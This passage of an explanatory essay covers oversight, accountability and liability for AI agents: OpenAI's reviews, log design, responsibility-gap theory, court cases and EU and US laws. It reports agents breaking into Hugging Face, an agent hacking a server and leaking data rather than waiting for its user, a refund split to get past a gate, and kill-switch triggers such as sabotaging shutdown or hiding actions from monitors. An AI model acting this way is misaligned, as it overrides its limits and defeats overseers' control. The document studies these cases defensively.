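OpenAI also divides a model's lifecycle into research, use by its own staff and release to the public, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, it relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it can't yet be sure how the model will behave. When staff start using the model, it gets much wider access, including to the internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI then has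 to rely more on the model's trained behaviour and on system-level controls.

For automated research, the most important review is probably the one before staff use a new model, because they can use it to build its successor long before the public sees either. OpenAI writes that its internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, which leaves open how often either does so.

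Outside assessors began to examine some of the evidence in November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting safeguards, that demanding tests don't provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Each claim is specific enough that the assessors could find it false.

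The assessors have less access than OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, who objects that no assessor can read internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the assessments.

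### Whether review can keep pace

Critics of automated research worry that agents will change models faster than people can check them. OpenAI has also warned that people could lose practical control of AI development if AI does more of the work, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), finds that progress has already outpaced several practices for overseeing advanced systems, and that risks now appear during development.

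Reviewers also have to replace their evidence as models improve. According to OpenAI, a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next. The resulting errors can make a model look worse than it is. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to behave better in real use, so the scores were more reliable for comparing models than for predicting how often one would misbehave.

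The reply is that developers can choose the pace. If nobody may use a new model until it passes review, a slow review delays the model instead of letting it through unchecked. If each generation needs a six-week review before it can help build the next, a company can complete at most eight cycles a year, however fast its agents work. OpenAI gave this kind of reason for slowing its scaling in August, and accepts that its newer requirements delay releases.

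A waiting period limits the number of steps but not their size. More capable agents could make more changes in each generation, so a six-week review would cover a smaller share of them. Reviewers can use AI to read more, but then they need evidence that the model under review has not influenced that AI. Waiting also puts a company at a greater disadvantage if its rivals don't wait. OpenAI says that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening today and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe. It wants international standards partly because, as BusinessToday reports, no company or country can solve that competitive problem alone.

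## Records, responsibility and liability

If these safeguards fail and the airline's agent cancels forty valid bookings, somebody has to answer for it. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), written for a debate about European institutions, describes accountability as a relationship between an *actor* and a *forum*, such as a court, a regulator or a manager. The actor has to explain its conduct, the forum can question and judge it, and the actor may face consequences.

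This definition of accountability is narrower than the word's everyday meaning. An airline that publishes its agent's error rate is transparent, but that alone doesn't make it accountable, because no particular forum has to examine the figures. Consulting passengers before the agent launches gives them influence, whereas accountability concerns what the airline has already done. The consequences only have to be possible, and a body other than the forum may impose them. Bovens gives the example of ombudsmen, who in many countries can't formally punish anyone but can still be very effective at getting redress.

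An agent can write an explanation, but it can't pay damages or lose a job, so a person or an organisation has to be accountable for its actions. Whoever is accountable needs records to explain what the agent did.

### What to record

| Question a forum may ask | Record that answers it |
|---|---|
| Who set the task, and with what authority? | The customer's verified identity, the operator, each delegation to another agent |
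| What was running? | Versions of the model, its instructions, the rules and the tools |
| What information did it have? | Messages, tool results and database values at that moment |
| What did it try to do? | Every proposed action, including blocked ones, with the gate's verdict |
| Who approved it? | The approver, the time taken and the exact text on the screen |
| What happened next? | The tool's response, and any stop, override or reversal |

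The airline needs the versions because staff may have corrected a rule since the incident, and testing the new rule would not reveal the old fault. Blocked actions matter because they can help explain the permitted ones. Two refunds of $350 look ordinary, but they may be an attempt to get around the gate if it had just rejected one of $700. The text on the approval screen shows how much the clerk could have known when she approved the action.

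If every program signs in with the airline's one credential, the booking system's log shows only that the airline cancelled booking K7Q2. An *agent identifier* is a unique label for one agent or one run of it. For accountability, the label must be linked to whatever started the agent and to someone responsible for it. A log entry might then show that a sub-agent acted for run 12 of the booking agent, which the airline operated at a particular customer's request. Because anyone can copy a label, the agent's software should also sign each request with a secret cryptographic key. The signature shows that the sender had the key, but the key may have been stolen.

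In May 2026, an attack involving hundreds of packages forced RubyGems, a software registry, to pause new sign-ups. Without identifiers to work from, independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents because package names contained "oai" and the code looked machine-written, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Signed identifiers would have been better evidence, but an agent that has escaped its permitted environment may not use them. A registry would get the full benefit of signed identifiers only if it refused unsigned uploads.

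### A log that reveals changes

An airline facing a lawsuit has a motive to edit its own log. A *hash chain* makes editing detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and each new entry's code depends on both the entry and the code before it. Here is a toy version that uses only the refund amounts:

```
new code = last three digits of (7 × previous code + amount)
```

Starting from zero, the codes are as follows:

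| Entry | Original code | Code if someone deletes entry 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Refund $120, allowed | 120 | 120 |
| 2. Refund $700, blocked | 540 | – |
| 3. Refund $350, allowed | 130 | 190 |
| 4. Refund $350, allowed | 260 | 680 |

Deleting the blocked refund changes every later code. Anyone who knows that the last code was 260 can recalculate the chain and detect the change. This toy code would be easy to forge, but real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a different text with the same code.

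The airline could still delete the entry, recalculate everything after it and present the new chain as the original. It therefore has to send the latest code regularly to someone it doesn't control, such as an auditor. If it does so every hour, it can secretly rewrite at most the last hour of entries. The chain also doesn't detect entries that were false or missing from the start.

### What a log can't show

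Even a complete log doesn't show why a model chose an action. It can include the model's written reasoning, which is useful but may not be accurate. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* gives an example in which a user tells her assistant agent to sign her up for a class at midnight. The server holding her data is down, so the agent hacks into it and leaks other people's information. The agent's written reasoning included that it would normally check with her first, but that she was asleep and the class might fill up. This shows that the model had produced a reason to ask her before it went ahead, but doesn't prove that the risk of a full class caused the decision.

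Investigators can test a suspected cause by replaying the recorded situation with one thing changed. Suppose the booking agent cancels in 95 of 100 replays that include a notice of a schedule change, and in 2 of 100 without it. The notice very probably triggered the cancellations, but investigators still don't know why the model treated it as grounds for cancelling. To run these replays, the airline needs access to the same model version, which its supplier may have withdrawn.

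### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is justly responsible. People are responsible only for what they control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operator can learn from the manual what it will do. She is responsible for the results if the machine works as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.

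Matthias imagines a lift that keeps learning from the traffic in its building. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory. The mistake isn't clearly a defect either, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge.

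The usual reply is that somebody chose to use the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin. Likewise, the airline can predict that its agent will wrongly cancel some bookings, though not which ones, and it decides how many bookings the agent can cancel in an hour.

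Matthias accepts part of this. He says a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without warning of their dangers, but he distinguishes this from responsibility for what one lift did. The two sides therefore disagree partly about whether a person has to answer for the particular act or for the decision to take the risk. For the airline's passengers, responsibility for the decision is usually enough. The reply is weaker when the people deploying a system had no reasonable way to discover the risk.

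By 2023 Matthias was emphasising corporate power. The Irish Times (2023) reported his view that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple. In Bovens's terms, a responsible actor may exist but face no forum strong enough to impose consequences.

### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces it to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 and notes that it still has no universally accepted definition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for it.

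The first, *tracking*, means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them, and would still do so if circumstances changed. One image classifier told wolves from huskies successfully but did not track the right thing. Researchers found that it was relying on snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

The second, *tracing*, is that the system's conduct leads back to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and that others may justly blame them for its effects. The person does not have to be in control at the time. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely when she crashes, but her responsibility traces back to her decision to drink.

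In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. To meet the tracking condition, the system had to respond to the relevant reason, which was that a car must not hit people, including people who cross in the wrong place. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the software made no allowance for pedestrians outside crosswalks. Like the wolf classifier, it depended on the background. Tracking applies to the car and its operator together, so an attentive operator could have made up for the software's weakness. The operator was not watching the road, so the combined system failed the condition.

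The tracing condition is harder to judge. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a gap that arises when programmers know a machine's limits but leave responsibility to its users, while the users accept responsibility but overestimate the machine. This may have happened at Uber, but somebody there decided to switch off the car's emergency braking and rely on one operator. If that person was in a position to understand the danger and their own responsibility for it, the condition was met, and responsibility traces to them as well as to the operator.

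A system can satisfy both conditions and still behave badly. A commander who knowingly sends a weapon that can't distinguish civilians from soldiers may have meaningful control over it, and if so is clearly to blame for an unlawful attack.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title phrase for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, although she had limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, blaming the nearest operator protects the technology's reputation.

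One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and the press blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and the reading the operators used instead was misleading. Managers had also ignored repeated problems with the filters where the trouble began.

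Within days of the Tempe crash, the police chief suggested that Uber would probably not be at fault and that the operator might face charges. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and received three years' supervised probation. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program and only listening to the television show. They also argued that a crash was inevitable once Uber had removed the second employee from the car.

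The case fits Elish's description only partly. The operator could have braked if she had been watching the road, and the NTSB named her failure to watch it as the main cause. She had more control than the staff at Three Mile Island. But the NTSB also listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and ineffective oversight of its drivers among the contributing causes. Only the operator faced criminal charges, and because she pleaded guilty, no trial examined how much of the blame belonged to the people who had designed her job.

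Elish also describes a case in which operators were not blamed. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25 radiation machine to give patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that no dose had been delivered. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. People are more likely to blame the operator when an accident becomes public before anyone has studied the system. The airline can protect its clerks by preserving what was on their screens and waiting for the evidence before it blames anyone.

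### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Legal liability doesn't always require the kind of control that moral blame does. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Another page of the site said the airline didn't give the discount after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

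In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated a chatbot's misleading statement as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that its statement was misleading and made negligently, that he reasonably relied on it, and that he lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal replied that this amounted to calling the chatbot a separate legal entity, when it was just part of the website. It also found that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

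A company without records can lose on a point it might have won. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Air Canada supplied no evidence of the correct fare, and the tribunal inferred that any such evidence would not have helped the airline. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88, the difference between the C$1,630.36 he had paid and the C$979.48 the flights should have cost, plus interest and fees.

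The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a wrong answer to a customer. Under US law, an agent's purchases can bind its operator too. The law firm Dickinson Wright explains that most states recognise contracts made by "electronic agents" even if no human reviewed them. It is harder to decide who should pay when an agent harms a stranger.

### Agents that break into other companies' systems

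OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. US hacking law generally requires intent. The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* cites law firms' view that no court has decided how to establish intent when a program acts without a human's direction. In August, an appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to win a hacking claim against Perplexity, whose agents had entered customers' Amazon accounts. Those agents were acting for human users, so the ruling does little to clarify how the law treats agents that act without a human's direction.

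A victim can claim negligence instead, and must then show that the company failed to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Usually only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable, so each publicised break-in makes it harder for a company to argue that the next one was unforeseeable. California's Assembly Bill 316 prevents companies from escaping liability by arguing that the AI was to blame. They can still argue that their conduct didn't cause the injury or that others share responsibility.

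Hugging Face decided not to sue OpenAI, but others did. A non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, filed a case in September under California's anti-hacking and unfair-competition laws, seeking an injunction against unauthorised access to other people's computers. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) notes that the group doesn't believe it was hacked itself, so the court may first have to decide whether the group can sue. OpenAI says the case is completely without merit. The National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026) describes a second suit, brought by Florida's attorney general against both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

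California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance. The nuisance claim concerns how OpenAI chose to test its agents, and whether the potential harm outweighed the social value. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Counting every agent or affected computer as a separate violation would raise the penalty, but an injunction that changed how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

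### The EU's new product rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they judge whether it is defective, and a manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. This largely removes the excuse available to the maker of Matthias's lift, at least for the kinds of damage the directive covers.

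Records also matter in liability cases because a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial loss. A worker injured by a warehouse robot could claim under it, but a passenger whose booking the airline's agent cancelled would have to rely on her contract or on passenger-rights law.

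A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped people who claim that a company was at fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that the company's fault caused the system's output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims based on fault therefore still depend on each country's law.

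### When an agent exceeds its instructions

Suppose a customer asks to move one passenger to Saturday, and the booking agent cancels the whole family's tickets. The family can normally claim from the airline, which sold the tickets and chose the agent. The airline may then try to recover the money from its suppliers. How the loss should finally fall depends on what the records show:

| What the records show | Who should probably bear the loss |
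|---|---|
| The customer had asked to cancel all the tickets | The customer |
| The agent had access to every booking, with no gate or approval | The airline |
| A vendor's software sent the wrong passenger list to the cancellation tool | The vendor |
| The model ignored a clear limit, as the developer's own tests had shown it might | The developer, and also the airline if it knew |

Contracts can change this result. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. If forty families each need $400 for new tickets, the airline owes $16,000, and under terms like these it might have to bear the whole amount even in the last case. The families never signed that contract, so it doesn't reduce what they can claim.

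The suits over Hugging Face may not settle how to divide such losses between developers and operators, because OpenAI both built and ran the agents. A US Senate bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, would set a separate test for each in hacking cases. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage. A developer would be liable for failing to install reasonable safeguards when it knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack. Another bill, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

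Some cases would remain difficult under any of these tests. In *Panel*, Keith (2026) reports experts' doubts about open models modified by several parties and about harm that no person intended. The experts also discussed mandatory insurance, modeled on the US law that requires nuclear plants to carry insurance and share the cost of a major accident. Matthias had noted that societies already use insurance and taxes to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. Insurance would compensate victims without settling who was to blame, but a company would have less reason to prevent accidents if its premium didn't depend on its safety record.

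## What laws and standards require

Most liability rules take effect only after harm, but other laws require companies to prepare for human control in advance. The most detailed of these is the EU's AI Act, though its oversight rules cover only *high-risk* systems. These include systems in regulated products, such as medical devices, and those for listed uses, such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement.

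An airline's booking agent isn't on that list. Its provider's main duty is to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI. The law firm Cooley says this duty applies from 2 August 2026. If the same airline buys software that ranks job applicants, the full high-risk rules will apply.

### The five abilities in Article 14

The Act divides the work between the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build in the necessary measures or specify measures for the deployer to take. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists five abilities that overseers must have, "as appropriate and proportionate". The article prescribes no test for them, but a regulator could check each one at the airline:

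| Ability | Possible test of the hiring tool |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and monitor it for anomalies | Feed in applications with the work history missing, and time how long recruiters take to notice |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Insert wrong rankings and count how many recruiters accept |
| Interpret the output correctly | Ask recruiters what a score of 62 means and what could have changed it |
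| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Reverse a rejection and check that the applicant gets an interview |
| Stop the system in a safe state | Press stop halfway through a batch and check that no more rejections go out |

The test for automation bias in this table is stricter than the Act's requirement. Article 14 requires only that overseers can stay aware of the bias, and a recruiter could be aware of it and still accept every wrong ranking. In the NASA flight-simulator experiment, students knew that their automated aid could be wrong and still followed about two thirds of its wrong instructions. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) questions whether requiring awareness is enough. It also argues that the Act puts too much of this duty on providers, since the deployer controls much of the setting in which people come to over-rely on a system.

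A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a security camera against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each reviewer confirms 40% of false matches. Both will confirm only 16% if their mistakes are unrelated, but 40% if the second reviewer always follows the first. A regulator could therefore give pairs of reviewers known false matches and check how often both confirm one.

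The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match can do some of its worst damage in these areas, as the wrongful arrest in Detroit showed.

### Logs and competent people

Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and deployers must normally keep the logs they control for at least six months. For remote biometric identification, the logs must identify the people who verified each match. A regulator can test a log by picking an old decision and trying to reconstruct it. However, the Act does not expressly require a record of how long a reviewer spent on a decision or what was on her screen.

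The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies often assume an organisational chart is enough. A chart can't show whether a recruiter may reverse a ranking without her manager's permission or how much time she has for each application, but an inspector could find out both by watching her work.

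The EU weakened the Act's general duty to train staff in AI in July 2026, but the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that the more specific duty to assign competent overseers remains. Deployers must also suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A large company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

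### The new dates

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start for most listed uses on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. The stated reasons were that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| System | When the oversight rules apply |
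|---|---|
| New stand-alone system, such as a hiring tool | 2 December 2027 |
| AI embedded in a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery, such as a warehouse robot | Through equivalent rules under the Machinery Regulation, due by 2 August 2028 |
| System already on the market before its date | Only after a significant change to its design |
| The same, if intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

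The rules for existing systems give vendors a reason to release early. A vendor that sells its first copy of a hiring tool on 1 December 2027 can keep selling the same design without meeting Article 14, while a vendor that starts two days later must comply. A tool that is retrained every month may lose this exemption, depending on which updates regulators count as a significant change of design.

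### Harmonised standards

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a stop button "or a similar procedure" but does not specify how fast it must work. *Harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, are meant to supply such details. Companies may choose whether to use them. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the main benefit is that once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, authorities presume that a system which follows it meets the corresponding legal requirements, and they have to prove otherwise.

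The standard for human oversight is still a draft. Germany's standards body, DIN, published its version, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), in August and accepted comments until 7 October. The draft distinguishes between continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and later review of decisions. Its clauses cover reaction time, overloaded overseers, cases where no person could intervene in time, and the independence of the two reviewers in biometric identification. It also has a clause on testing for automation bias, whereas the Act mentions only awareness of it.

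Other standards are further along. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reported in July that drafts on logging, risk management and cybersecurity were open for comment, while those on bias and data quality had not yet reached that stage. National standards bodies had approved the quality management standard, but *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry from the European standards body CEN, lists it as not yet harmonised. The oversight standard must go through revision, a vote and the Commission's review in the less than 14 months between the end of its consultation and the December 2027 deadline. If it is late, providers will still have to comply, but without the presumption of conformity. In the meantime, some providers can use national guidance, such as a guideline on Article 14 from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor.

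### When human involvement is real

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented or a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the organisation must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

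Under guidance from Europe's data-protection authorities, having an employee sign each decision as a token gesture does not stop it from being "solely" automated. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a score for a woman whose loan application the bank then refused. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The ruling closed a gap, because SCHUFA would otherwise not have been treated as making a decision, and the bank might have been unable to explain the score.

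The airline could measure how strongly its recruiters draw on a ranking. It could give the same 100 fictitious applications to two similar groups of recruiters, attaching high scores for one group and low scores for the other. If the groups decide differently on 5 applications, the recruiters are mostly making their own decisions, whereas a difference on 90 would mean they are mostly following the score. Counting how often recruiters agree with the software would be less informative, because they might agree with a good ranking for their own reasons.

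### California's frontier law

US law has no general counterpart to Article 14. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a model, outside a test, deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk.

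The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Because the law lets developers choose most of their own safeguards, the state can check whether a company kept its published promises, but not whether those promises provided adequate human control. A breach is easier to prove when a developer has promised to halt a dangerous model within a minute than when it has promised an "appropriate response".

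### The AI Kill Switch Act

The federal government has already taken AI models offline without a law written for that purpose. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities at scale, so the order shut the models down worldwide. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's criticism that the government has this power but no coherent standard for when to use it.

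This episode is central to the sponsors' case for the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July. Lieu argues that officials had to improvise with a trade rule that had no risk thresholds and gave them no option between doing nothing and a global shutdown. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes the bill as a way to slow or stop systems that could cause catastrophic harm.

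The U.S. House text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers a system only if training it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices and the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue condition could exempt a new model until the year after its release, although the Department of Homeland Security could change the definitions.

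Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model's output, cut off users and shut the system down. They would have 15 days to report any of these incidents, unless it happened during structured testing:

- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction
- unintended behaviour causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- a system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
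- a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that kill switch proposals leave unclear who would activate the switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The bill is fairly clear about who. The Secretary of Homeland Security would decide, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and the company would carry out the order. Officials would get no direct access to the company's servers, according to Anadolu Agency.

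It is less clear what an order would shut off. The order would have to be proportionate, and officials could start by slowing a system, disabling one capability or moving its users to an earlier version. But a company can't shut down copies of a model that other people have downloaded. A shutdown could also leave the airline without its booking agent at short notice, because the company would only have to warn users "to the extent practicable".

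The bill is least settled on when the Secretary could issue an order. Three of the four triggers have no minimum level of harm, so a model that hid a trivial action from a monitor would qualify. Yet the Secretary could act only after an incident, even with strong evidence that one was about to occur. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Defying the order could cost the company $20 million a day.

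Lieu and Moran's bill might not have applied to the July break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside a structured test and involved a model OpenAI had not released.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, thinks the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law in time to stop a cyberattack. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) also quotes his warning that companies might treat the legal minimum as a "false baseline of safety" and stop competing to exceed it. He is probably right about speed, since three officials would need to be involved before the company received an order. The power would be more useful against a company that refused to stop a system or didn't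 believe anything was wrong.

Federal officials would have to use an audit, inspection or other review to verify that a company had carried out an order. The bill does not require practice shutdowns beforehand, though the department's rules could add them. As of 26 November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, the sponsors would have to introduce it again.

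### Singapore, China and weapons

Singapore's January 2026 framework for AI agents advises organisations to limit what agents can do, to require human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action, and to check regularly that this oversight still works. The framework is voluntary, but a customer could make following it a condition of a contract.

China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, commits the state to strengthening AI ethics rules and risk monitoring. On 3 November, according to the Chinese news site ifeng, the country's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Companies have no new testable duties until the government publishes the details.

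Weapons rules use similar language but usually give commanders more discretion. US Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires that autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing and, for many new weapons, approval by senior officials, but it does not require a person to approve each strike. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote it, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have used autonomous weapons since the 1980s, including ship defences that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argues for a standard of meaningful human control. After talks between Presidents Trump and Xi in November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions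 made with AI. Voice of America reported that neither side had put this in a written statement.

### Whether overseers have to catch errors

The AI Act requires human overseers to have training, authority, an understanding of the system and working controls. Critics often complain that such laws require a human to be present but not evidence that the human catches errors. The Act does require more than presence, but neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A team with training certificates, full authority and a working stop button could still do no better than the testers in Anthropic's coding study, who refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

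The Act gives regulators an indirect way to demand evidence. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If a provider assumes in its risk assessment that recruiters will catch 90% of wrongful rejections, a regulator can ask for the evidence behind that figure. A provider could avoid the question by never stating a figure, unless the final oversight standard requires one.

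The criticism applies more fully to the other laws. Under the GDPR, authorities look at whether a person really took part in a decision, not whether she improved it. A reviewer who reversed one ranking in five at random would look independent while making the results worse. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to stop a system, but it contains no test of whether their staff would notice that it needed to be stopped.

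Legislators have some reason not to set a single catch rate in law, since a rate suitable for hiring would be far too low for radiotherapy. They could still require each deployer to measure and report its own rate. The airline could mix 60 fictitious applications with known ranking errors into several thousand real ones. If recruiters caught 54 of the 60, their true catch rate would probably be between 80% and 95%. The airline would also have to count the correct rankings that recruiters overturned, because a recruiter who reversed every ranking would catch all 60 errors.
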